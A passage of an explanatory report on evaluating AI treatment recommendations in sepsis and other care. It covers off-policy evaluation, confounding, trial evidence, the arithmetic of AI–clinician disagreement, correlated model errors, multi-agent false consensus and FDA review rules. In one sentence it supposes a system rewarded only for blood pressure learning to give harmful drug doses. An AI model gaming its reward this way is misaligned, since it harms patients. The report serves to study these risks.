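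Whether an E-value of 1.46 is reassuring depends on which factors are missing. A missing factor with a stronger link to death needs a weaker link to the treatment to explain the result. If moving to comfort care tripled the risk of death, it would only have to be about 18% more common among the patients whose care did not match. That seems quite possible, so 1.46 isn't very reassuring. Zhang and colleagues got an even lower value, 1.24, for their comparison of adding vasopressin with norepinephrine alone.

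Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two *falsification tests*, which look for an association where there should not be one. In one, they checked whether matching the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. In the other, they replaced their rule with a crude one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock begins. Neither association was significant, with odds ratios of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) and 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30).

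These results offer only limited reassurance. Both intervals include 1.23, which is as far from no effect as 0.81 is in the other direction, so the tests could have missed a false association as large as the study's main result. The odd-hour test also can't detect confounding by comfort care, because patients in comfort care are as likely to die in an even hour as in an odd one. Starting vasopressin at two hours is a strange choice for something that should have no effect, because it is a real treatment that might help or harm patients.

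Another worry is that following almost any protocol may look beneficial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Of the patients whose care followed the protocol, 30.6% died in the hospital, compared with 52.6% of the others, and a difference remained after adjustment. Yet more than half of the OVISS rule's starts would have violated that protocol because the norepinephrine dose was too low. Both studies found lower mortality when care matched the rule being studied, although the two rules conflict. Perhaps patients with straightforward cases are more likely to be treated according to protocol.

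OVISS contains some evidence against this explanation, because matching a rule was not always associated with lower mortality in its data. The researchers tried three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds 4 millimoles per liter, and all three were associated with higher mortality than the clinicians' own decisions.

### How easily the result changes

Among the 628 test patients from the California hospitals where the rule was developed, the rule's estimated reward was 15 points higher than the clinicians', with an interval from −48 to 129. Because the interval includes zero, the study can't show that the rule would have done better than they did. The sample was small, but a hospital in that group would still have no clear local evidence for using the rule.

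The results also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour time blocks or weighted the parts of the reward equally. When they gave later rewards slightly less weight, the odds ratio moved from 0.81 to 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. Losing significance does not prove that there is no effect, but there is no medical reason to prefer one-hour blocks to two-hour blocks, and a real benefit of this size should still appear after such a change.

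Small hourly rewards can also offset the 20-point penalty for a death. The Bottom Line notes that each hour of survival earned one point, so counting only those points and the penalty, a patient who recovers and leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. A higher average reward is therefore weak evidence that patients were better off, and a reviewer should put more weight on the mortality result.

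Matching the rule was also associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). In earlier randomized trials, according to The Bottom Line, vasopressin had little effect on the rate of kidney problems. When an effect is far larger in an observational study than in trials of the same drug, confounding is a likely reason.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Researchers had a similar argument over the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It sorted patients into 750 states and, every four hours, recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood pressure drug doses. Komorowski's team concluded that the system's choices were better on average than those of human clinicians.

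*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) reports that in most of the simulation runs in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors did. Jeter and colleagues then built their own version of the system with data from 5,366 patients. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

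An AI can score well on past patient records by differing from doctors in the hardest cases. Some patients die despite good care, and those deaths count against the doctors. If the AI would have treated the same patients differently, the evaluation method gives their records almost no weight in the AI's score, so the deaths barely lower it.

Park and colleagues credit Jeter and colleagues with the related argument that rare actions can get high but noisy estimated values. Suppose doctors nearly always give a drug to very sick patients, and half of those treated die. Three similar patients do not get the drug, perhaps because a doctor at the bedside can see that they are recovering, and all three live. An algorithm that compares survival rates will recommend no drug. Unusual recommendations are especially likely to come from flukes of this kind.

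Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they had excluded rare actions for safety. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had actually received the recommended action. They said the no-drug policy scored high because the method evaluates it only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommended more use of blood pressure drugs than doctors did. They also objected that one patient's chart from a different model proved nothing about theirs, and said the system was not ready for clinical use.

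The objection about the single chart is fair. But according to the explanation of the no-drug score, the method can make a terrible policy look better than doctors by selecting healthy patients, and a milder version of this may have helped the AI Clinician too. Excluding rare actions also has limits, since 5% is a low threshold and the recommended action did not meet it in the other 237 states. Most importantly, the evidence that matters for a departing recommendation comes only from cases where the AI and the doctors differ, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed that researchers can infer little there.

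Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, published guidelines at about the same time. They advise readers of these studies to ask whether the AI had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate really depends on, and whether the system would behave as intended in future. A system rewarded only for good blood pressure, for example, might learn to give harmful doses of drugs that raise it.

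### Safety checks and warning signs

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later tested it for dangerous recommendations in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). With the help of experts, they defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving a patient with very low blood pressure no drugs and little or no fluid. Clinicians had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, and the AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. Retraining it with a penalty for these decisions reduced its number to 18,929.

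A hospital can use a test like this to rule out some bad recommendations without estimating outcomes, but the test can't show that the remaining recommendations help anyone. Some of the clinicians' apparent mistakes may also have been sensible decisions, made for reasons missing from the records.

The same paper reports an estimated value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 0 for the clinicians. As Jeter and colleagues describe the original scoring, survival earned 100 points and death lost 100. On that scale, 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient with sepsis survived. No known treatment comes close to that, so a reviewer should suspect the estimate before crediting the system.

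*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) reports checks that make this kind of failure easier to spot. It evaluates a sepsis policy that uses a language model. The test set had 500 patients, but the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient supplied two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers capped the ratio for each decision, and the cap changed 47% of the ratios.

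Lee does not treat these figures as conclusive about the policy, because the effective sample size does not apply to another method in the paper. That method trains a model to predict future rewards and can use every patient's record. But when few patients have received a treatment, the model's predictions about it are mostly extrapolation, so the method hides the shortage of data more than it solves it.

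*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned rules for giving stroke patients drugs that prevent clots. The data covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size for one rule was 93.6, or 0.2%, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. Two methods of estimating the rule's value also differed by 0.055, more than the 0.02 that the researchers allowed, though the difference fell to 0.007 after they adjusted the reward for confounding. A hospital can ask a developer for both checks. If an estimate fails either one, that is a good reason to disregard it, but passing both does not rule out an unrecorded factor that biases both methods equally.

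### What randomized trials have found

A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance, so unrecorded factors should be about equally common in each group if the trial is large enough. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a trial in which 778 patients with septic shock received norepinephrine with or without vasopressin. Adding vasopressin did not improve survival overall, but among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those who received vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those who didn't.

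Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the finding about milder shock to support their rule, which also treats less severe cases. But they report a P value of 0.10 for the difference between milder and more severe shock, so it could easily be due to chance. Murray and colleagues cite a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) across trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The benefit in OVISS is larger than they would expect from this evidence, though they say better timing might explain it.

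The 13-hospital trial of when to start vasopressin now appears to have a result. In *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) explain that the hospitals, all run by Intermountain Health, switched every month between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it at 0.4. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (October 2026) reported that Intermountain researchers had found that starting vasopressin earlier did not improve survival. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) gives the study's size as 3,959 patients in 13 hospitals, which fits the same trial.

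Peltan and colleagues had expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-percentage-point fall in mortality. A trial with nearly twice as many patients would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one OVISS suggested, if starting earlier were enough to produce it.

The trial compared two fixed thresholds, and doctors were free to ignore the assigned one. It did not test the OVISS rule, which could still be better than either threshold if it picks out the patients who benefit well enough. But the only evidence that it does is the retrospective analysis. A doctor who gets a recommendation to start vasopressin early can no longer defend following it by saying that earlier is generally better.

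The AI Clinician favored less fluid and more use of low-dose blood pressure drugs than doctors did, and a trial has also tested this general approach indirectly. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) randomly assigned emergency patients either to restricted fluids with early blood pressure drugs or to more fluids with later drugs. The two groups did equally well on the main outcome, days alive and out of the hospital. One clinician commenting on the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal was uneasy about calling the approaches equivalent because more patients had died in the early-drug group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

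### What each kind of evidence can justify

The list below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest. This order assumes that each study is done well, since a badly run trial can be weaker evidence than a careful analysis of records.

1. **A plausible mechanism.** Patients in septic shock have unusually low levels of their own vasopressin, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, so replacing it makes biological sense. That justifies research. By itself it justifies treatment only when the patient has no good alternative, as Joseph Coates did not.

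2. **Results in treated patients with no comparison group.** The study of 266 people who went without anticoagulants for small lung clots is an example. Such data can show how often something goes wrong. They can justify acting if doctors already know what would happen otherwise, for instance in a disease that is almost always fatal.

3. **Off-policy evaluation of a learned rule.** This can justify running a trial of the rule. It may also support a small adjustment to existing practice if the effective sample size is large and the result survives reasonable changes to the analysis. It is not enough for a risky departure, because the records contain so few patients who received that care.

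4. **An adjusted comparison of the specific action.** Consistent results from several such studies can help a doctor choose between options that peers already accept. The results for early vasopressin are not consistent. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit, but they report that White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, found signs of one when doctors started the drug within six hours.

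5. **A randomized trial of a similar action.** The Intermountain trial is strong evidence about starting vasopressin at a fixed low threshold. A positive result would have justified earlier treatment in general, but not every recommendation of an AI system that tends to start early.

6. **A randomized trial of the recommendation itself.** If patients whose doctors receive the AI's advice do better than patients whose doctors do not, a hospital can justify routine use, even against majority practice. The doctor still has to check that this patient would have qualified for the trial, and that the developer has not changed the system since.

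## How much weight to give the AI when it and professionals disagree

Few AI recommendations that depart from majority practice are supported by a randomized trial. Without one, a doctor can use probability to estimate roughly how much weight to give the recommendation as evidence when the system is usually right but several colleagues would do something else. The estimate depends on how accurate the system and each colleague are, and on whether the colleagues reached their opinions independently.

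### The AI against one clinician, then three

Suppose a question has only two answers, such as whether a patient needs a certain drug, and both are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. An AI system is right 90% of the time and a clinician 80%. Their errors are *independent*, which means that the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the clinician is. In 100 such cases:

- both are right in 72 (0.9 × 0.8)
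- only the AI is right in 18 (0.9 × 0.2)
- only the clinician is right in 8 (0.1 × 0.8)
- both are wrong in 2 (0.1 × 0.2).

They disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them, or 69%.

Now suppose that three clinicians, each right 80% of the time, independently give one answer and the AI, which is right 90% of the time, gives the other. The probability that the AI is right and all three clinicians are wrong is 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072. The probability that the AI is wrong and all three are right is 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512. The AI is therefore right in 0.0072/(0.0072 + 0.0512), or about 12%, of these disagreements.

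Odds make the pattern easier to see. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and each clinician's are 4 to 1, so every independent clinician on the other side divides the AI's odds by 4. Against $n$ clinicians:

$$\text{odds that the AI is right} = \frac{9}{4^n}$$

If one clinician disagrees with the AI, the AI has a 69% chance of being right. That chance falls to 36% if two disagree and 12% if three do. An AI that was right 99% of the time would still be more likely to be right than wrong against three such clinicians (61%), but not against four (28%).

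The clinicians' advantage disappears if they are not independent. If all three repeat one guideline, and the guideline is right 80% of the time, they count as one opinion and the AI's chance of being right returns to 69%. Partial dependence has almost the same effect. If the three repeat the guideline in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the AI is right 59% of the time when all three oppose it. This is because three independent clinicians are rarely all wrong at once, so when all three are wrong, it is usually because they repeated a wrong guideline.

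When an AI recommendation departs from majority practice, a reviewer needs to know how many independent opinions the majority contains. Ten colleagues who all cite the same guideline add little evidence beyond the guideline itself. The guideline alone can still be strong evidence. If it rests on good trials and is right 95% of the time, the AI is right in only 32% of its disagreements with it.

### Checking the arithmetic against real disagreements

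The AI's errors may also overlap with the clinician's, since some cases are hard for everyone. For a yes-or-no question, the AI's share of correct answers in disagreements depends only on its accuracy $a$, the clinician's accuracy $c$ and the rate $D$ at which they disagree:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - c}{2D}$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 + 0.10/0.52, or 69%. If their errors overlapped so much that they disagreed in only 12% of cases, the AI would be right in 92% of the disagreements. The percentage rises because greater overlap removes equal numbers of cases where only the AI is right and cases where only the professionals are right, and there are fewer of the second kind to begin with.

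In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), Goh, Du and colleagues had 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The AI was right in 174 of its 319 disagreements with consultants (55%), 238 of 380 with senior residents (63%) and 560 of 838 with junior residents (67%). These counts match the readings the radiologists made while they could see the AI's output, so they had already had a chance to change their minds.

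The overall share combines two kinds of disagreement with very different results. The AI was right in 157 of 236 readings (67%) when only the AI flagged a cancer, but in 17 of 83 (20%) when only the consultant did.

Cancer is also far rarer in ordinary screening than in this study. If 1 woman in 100 had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of the AI's flags that a consultant rejected would be correct. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the AI is right in the same kind of disagreement and in similar patients, rather than how accurate it is overall.

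### Where the simple model fails

Many medical questions have more than two possible answers, so the AI and the clinician can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose the AI gets a hard diagnosis right 60% of the time and the clinician 50%. If their errors are independent, then in 100 cases only the AI is right in 30, only the clinician in 20, and neither in 20. If they also never choose the same wrong diagnosis, they disagree in all 70 of these cases. The AI is right in 30 of them, or 43%, so it is more likely than the clinician to be right but still wrong more often than not.

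On difficult cases, the AI and the physician often both miss the correct diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five older models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. Each model left the correct diagnosis out of its top five in between 34% and 54% of cases. An individual physician listed it in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed.

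Accuracy can also fall on unusual cases, which probably produce many of the AI recommendations that depart from majority practice. If the AI's accuracy drops to 70% while the clinician's stays at 80%, the AI is right in only 37% of their disagreements. But clinicians may lose more accuracy than the AI. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of physicians on 40 cases. The model correctly diagnosed 13 cases that most physicians in both groups missed, and it missed none that most senior physicians got right. This result may not apply to other unusual cases, because a rare disease with a textbook description may be easier for a model to diagnose than a common disease in an unusual patient.

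The model also depends on both sides having the same information. If Dr. Parker, the doctor in the blood clot example, has learned something at the bedside that settles the question, the AI's usual 90% does not apply to that case. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* describes a way to detect such a difference in information. Where an AI and clinicians disagreed about whether a patient's eye disease was active, three senior specialists graded the case again without seeing either answer, first from the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, then with the full record. If reviewers agree with the AI on the scan alone but with the clinician on the full record, information the AI lacked probably explains the disagreement.

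Real figures can be far from 69%. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans, and a specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report on all but two. Some of the differences were only about a nodule's size or location, and a colleague's agreement does not prove that the report was right. Still, a hospital with results like these would have little reason to give the AI's output much weight when it differs from the radiologist's report.

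### When several AI systems agree

A doctor who doubts an AI recommendation can easily ask another AI. If the second system is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first's, the two are right in 95% of the cases where they agree and a single clinician disagrees with them. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. The same algebra works for any kind of error. If the models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors:

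$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1 e_2\,(1-e_1)(1-e_2)}$$

If two AI systems are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are independent and in 4.6% when their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Suppose the first AI disagrees with one clinician and the second AI agrees with the first. With that correlation, the second AI's agreement raises the first AI's chance of being right from 69% to 82%. With independent errors, it would rise to 95%.

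A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent opinions. For $k$ models with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

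The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible minority readings.

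Better models do not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

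A vote among models can also discard a correct minority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) similarly found that groups of three models gained little or nothing over their best member, while dangerously overconfident errors mostly became more common.

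Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

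Choosing a second system from a different developer gives only limited protection against shared errors. In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A hospital should therefore choose a second system mainly for its accuracy on the relevant kind of case.

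The same researchers describe a check that works without knowing the right answer. A reviewer could ask two systems whether monitoring is safer than anticoagulants for a patient, then ask each the reverse in a separate conversation. A system that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if both systems do so, they share an error. The check cannot detect errors when the systems consistently give the same wrong answer.

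Asking a second AI to find mistakes in the first one's recommendation has another weakness. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) points out that this task requires distinguishing a wrong decision from one that is unconventional but appropriate. When the study gave models two versions of a case, one with an error and one without, they could find the relevant text but gave the same verdict on both.

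### False consensus in teams of AI agents

Some medical AI products simulate a meeting of specialists. AI agents with roles such as "radiologist" or "surgeon" discuss a case, and another agent usually combines their views. A unanimous recommendation from such a team looks like agreement among several experts.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six of these systems. They ran each one on six sets of medical questions, three with text only and three with images. They used four models for each kind of question and 100 questions for each combination of system, model and question set, for 14,400 cases in all. Every agent within a team ran on the same model, so agents labeled as different specialists had the same underlying knowledge.

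The researchers and two clinical experts used a sample of earlier transcripts to list ten ways the discussions could go wrong. A separate AI then checked all 14,400 cases for these failures.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their initial views instead of checking the evidence again | 98.4% |
| An agent did not use the specialist knowledge its role called for | 42.7% |
| The final answer relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
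| An agent stated a fact or visual finding that the case did not support | 16.6% |
| The final answer ignored contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| An incorrect majority suppressed a correct minority view | 5.1% |

In one case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their views treated the conflict as a difference in terminology. In another, two specialists agreed on a reading of a pelvic scan, but the final answer followed a different reading from the agent labeled "Radiology".

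More discussion did not fix these problems. Reliance on an agent's role appeared in 35% of first attempts to combine the agents' views and 69% of third attempts. Cases that reached a third attempt were probably harder, which may explain part of the increase.

The exact rates are uncertain because the AI auditor was stricter than human experts. On 400 test cases, it missed six failures that the experts found but reported 48 that they did not. The questions also came from exams and research datasets, not from real patient care. Even so, a hospital should count a team of agents that share a model as roughly one opinion. It should also ask to see the dissenting views, since the team may have considered an unusual but correct recommendation and dropped it.

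### Defer, overrule or ask another doctor

Philosophers and ethicists have proposed different rules for a doctor who disagrees with an AI. In the example with one clinician, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Correct decisions in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 90 |
| Always follow the first clinician | 80 |
| When they disagree, follow an independent second clinician | 92.8 |
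| The same, but the second clinician always repeats the first | 80 |

Bjerring and Busch's view that a doctor should believe an AI system with superior knowledge is a form of deference. As Pozzi and colleagues explain, Bjerring and Busch allow that a doctor's practical know-how may excuse a departure from the AI's recommendation, but the doctor has to justify it. The arithmetic supports deference when the AI is more accurate on this kind of case and only one clinician disagrees, but not when two or more independent clinicians disagree with the same AI.

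Grote and Berens make a milder case for deferring to the algorithm. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, and suggest that deferring seems reasonable because the algorithm probably learned from several experts. But the algorithm's measured accuracy already reflects what it gained from those experts, so counting them again as extra votes would be a mistake. The argument is weaker still when the algorithm recommends a treatment that most experts would reject, because then it is not passing on their agreement.

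The World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the European Union's AI Act all call for humans to be able to override medical AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that these rules don't specify when a person should do so. Being able to override the AI is a sensible safeguard, but if clinicians did it in every disagreement, the hospital would lose the AI's advantage and be left with the clinician's 80%.

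Doctors who overrule the AI selectively can also do badly. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' initial diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right in 96% of the 395 assessments where they then accepted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 32% of the 104 where they rejected it. Specialist professors were right 42% of the time when they rejected it.

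A doctor is clearly right to overrule the system when it has made an identifiable error. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, give the example of a machine that misreads a scan and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. They distinguish such malfunctions, and plain mistakes by the doctor, from cases where both conclusions are reasonable. A doctor should correct obvious errors before using any of the arithmetic here. Kempt and colleagues also worry that doctors will feel they have to justify every disagreement with a machine, which could make them less willing to suggest a rare diagnosis.

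Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a doctor must consult another physician if the AI's diagnosis contradicts their own. They argue that two doctors can explain their thinking to each other and share responsibility, which an AI system cannot do.

The rule performs best in the table because the second clinician catches many of the first one's errors. If the second clinician agrees with the AI, the AI's chance of being right rises from 69% to 90%; if not, it falls to 36%. But this benefit depends on the two clinicians judging independently. A second clinician who relies on the same guideline as the first, or who hears the first one's view before forming their own, may add nothing.

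Pozzi and colleagues object to the rule on practical grounds. Treatment for a pulmonary embolism must start promptly, so waiting for a second doctor could harm the patient. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, leaving the first doctor with more disagreement than before.

### When the doctor and the AI agree

The rule of disagreement does not require a second opinion when the doctor and the AI agree. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply that agreement should need as much justification as disagreement, because a doctor and an AI can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. In the original example, they agree in 74 of 100 cases and are wrong in 2 of those. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they would agree in about 84 cases and be wrong in 7 of them, all without a second opinion.

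A rule that requires a second opinion only when the doctor and the AI disagree has a serious gap. If a doctor already favors an unusual treatment and the AI recommends it too, the rule does not require a second opinion, even though most of the profession would object. It would be better to require one whenever a recommendation departs from majority practice, whether or not the treating doctor agrees with it.

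Hospitals can measure how often clinicians and the AI are both wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit in which clinicians record their decisions before seeing the AI's, and evaluators then score both. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the AI in 6.0% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in just 0.71%, so the hospital should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions. The audit also shows how often the AI is right when the two disagree. In this example, if each question has only two possible answers, the AI is right in 8 of every 14 disagreements, or 57%.

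Auditing whether an AI and professionals make the same errors requires many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. If a system's errors really were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that it meets this limit, and an audit of 20,000 cases only a 60% chance. Errors can also stop being independent when the system is in use. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which an AI reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, but 3% of the time when it answered first.

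Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single protocol can handle every disagreement. They think all three rules wrongly assume that the doctor must either follow the AI or overrule it. The doctor could instead adjust a dose, repeat a test or refer the patient to another specialist. Dr. Parker, who favored monitoring while the AI recommended full-dose anticoagulation, might choose a short course of anticoagulants. A disagreement can also be useful as a sign that the case is uncertain.

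The best response varies from case to case. In the calculation, changing only the number of independent clinicians moves the AI's chance of being right from 69% to 12%. But a hospital still needs a default for busy nights, and asking for an independent opinion is a reasonable one unless waiting is dangerous or a quick test could settle the matter.

### How likely is likely enough

A recommendation with a 69% chance of being right may still be a bad one to follow, and one with a 12% chance may be worth trying. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is right, $B$ the benefit of following it if it is right, and $H$ the harm of following it if it is wrong, both compared with majority practice. Following the AI has a positive expected value when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which means:

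$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If the benefit is 10 and the harm is 5, the threshold is 5/15, or 33%. A doctor could follow the AI against one clinician, when it has a 69% chance of being right, but not against three independent ones, when it has a 12% chance. If the harm is 40 instead, the threshold is 40/50, or 80%, and even 69% is too low. The units can be anything that measures both outcomes, such as months of good health. Patients may weigh the same outcomes differently, so two patients with the same disease can have different thresholds.

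For a dying patient with no good alternative, the possible harm may be small, although a failed treatment can still reduce their comfort and shorten the time they have left. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1, the threshold is 9%, so following the AI could be reasonable even though three independent specialists disagree. Joseph Coates was in roughly this situation.

A second opinion is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. For the treatment with a possible harm of 40, a 69% chance that the AI is right is too low for the doctor to go ahead. An independent second clinician would side with the AI in 62% of such disagreements, and that agreement would raise the chance to 90%, which is enough. But if waiting reduced the benefit from 10 to 4, the threshold would rise to 91%, and even the second clinician's support would not justify the treatment.

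If the possible harm is only 5, the second opinion would not change the doctor's decision to follow the AI. Even if the second clinician sided with the first, the AI would still have a 36% chance of being right, just above the 33% threshold. The doctor would therefore have no reason to wait.

Being able to stop a treatment early reduces the harm if the AI is wrong. If close monitoring would let a doctor stop a drug before it did serious damage, the harm might fall from 40 to 5 and the threshold from 80% to 33%. This only works if warning signs appear in time, and with an anticoagulant the first sign of a mistake may be a bleed in the brain.

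An inexpensive test can be more useful than another opinion. Suppose a test is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true, and its errors are independent of everyone else's. If it supports the AI, the chance that the AI is right rises from 69% to 98%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 11%. Either result would make it clear whether each treatment is worth giving.

The threshold for ordering a test is also much lower than for treatment. In the screening example, only about 2% of the AI's flags that a consultant rejected would be correct, which is far too low to justify surgery. But if the benefit of finding a cancer early is 100 times the harm of a needless ultrasound, the threshold for the ultrasound is about 1%, and the woman should have one.

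## Making human review a real check

A second opinion improves a decision only if the person giving it examines the case. A doctor who glances at an AI recommendation and clicks "approve" does little to protect the patient, even though the record will include a human review.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose again that an AI system recommends monitoring the 75-year-old with a small lung clot instead of giving anticoagulants. The reviewer must be able to understand the case independently, by reading the record and scans and, if possible, talking to the patient. In the worked example, the model treated an ultrasound of the right leg as if it covered both legs. A reviewer who read only the model's summary would repeat the mistake.

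The reviewer must also be able to see what information and studies the system based its advice on, and how well it has done with similar patients.

Both tasks take time. If reading the record takes ten minutes and the hospital allows two, the reviewer can judge only whether the advice looks familiar. Advice that departs from majority practice usually looks unfamiliar, so a rushed reviewer will either reject it for that reason or accept it on trust.

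Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it means writing to the head of department, busy doctors will accept it. A hospital can avoid this by asking for a short reason either way.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many kinds of medical software as devices. Software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software that analyzes medical images isn't exempt because it fails the first. The fourth criterion is that the developer intends health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

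The FDA (2026) issued the current version of this guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing one from January 6. It recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the information the software needs, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

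The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the user probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not explained which decisions are time-critical. A system that told doctors hour by hour whether to start vasopressin in septic shock would probably count as software for such decisions.

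The fourth criterion helps determine which software is exempt from device regulation, but it does not require doctors to check anything. It concerns what the developer intends and discloses, so software can meet it even if doctors never look at the basis of the advice. Hospitals can still use software that fails it, under FDA oversight.

The guidance is stricter about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A developer would have trouble showing that only one option is appropriate when the recommendation departs from majority practice, since most doctors would consider something else appropriate.

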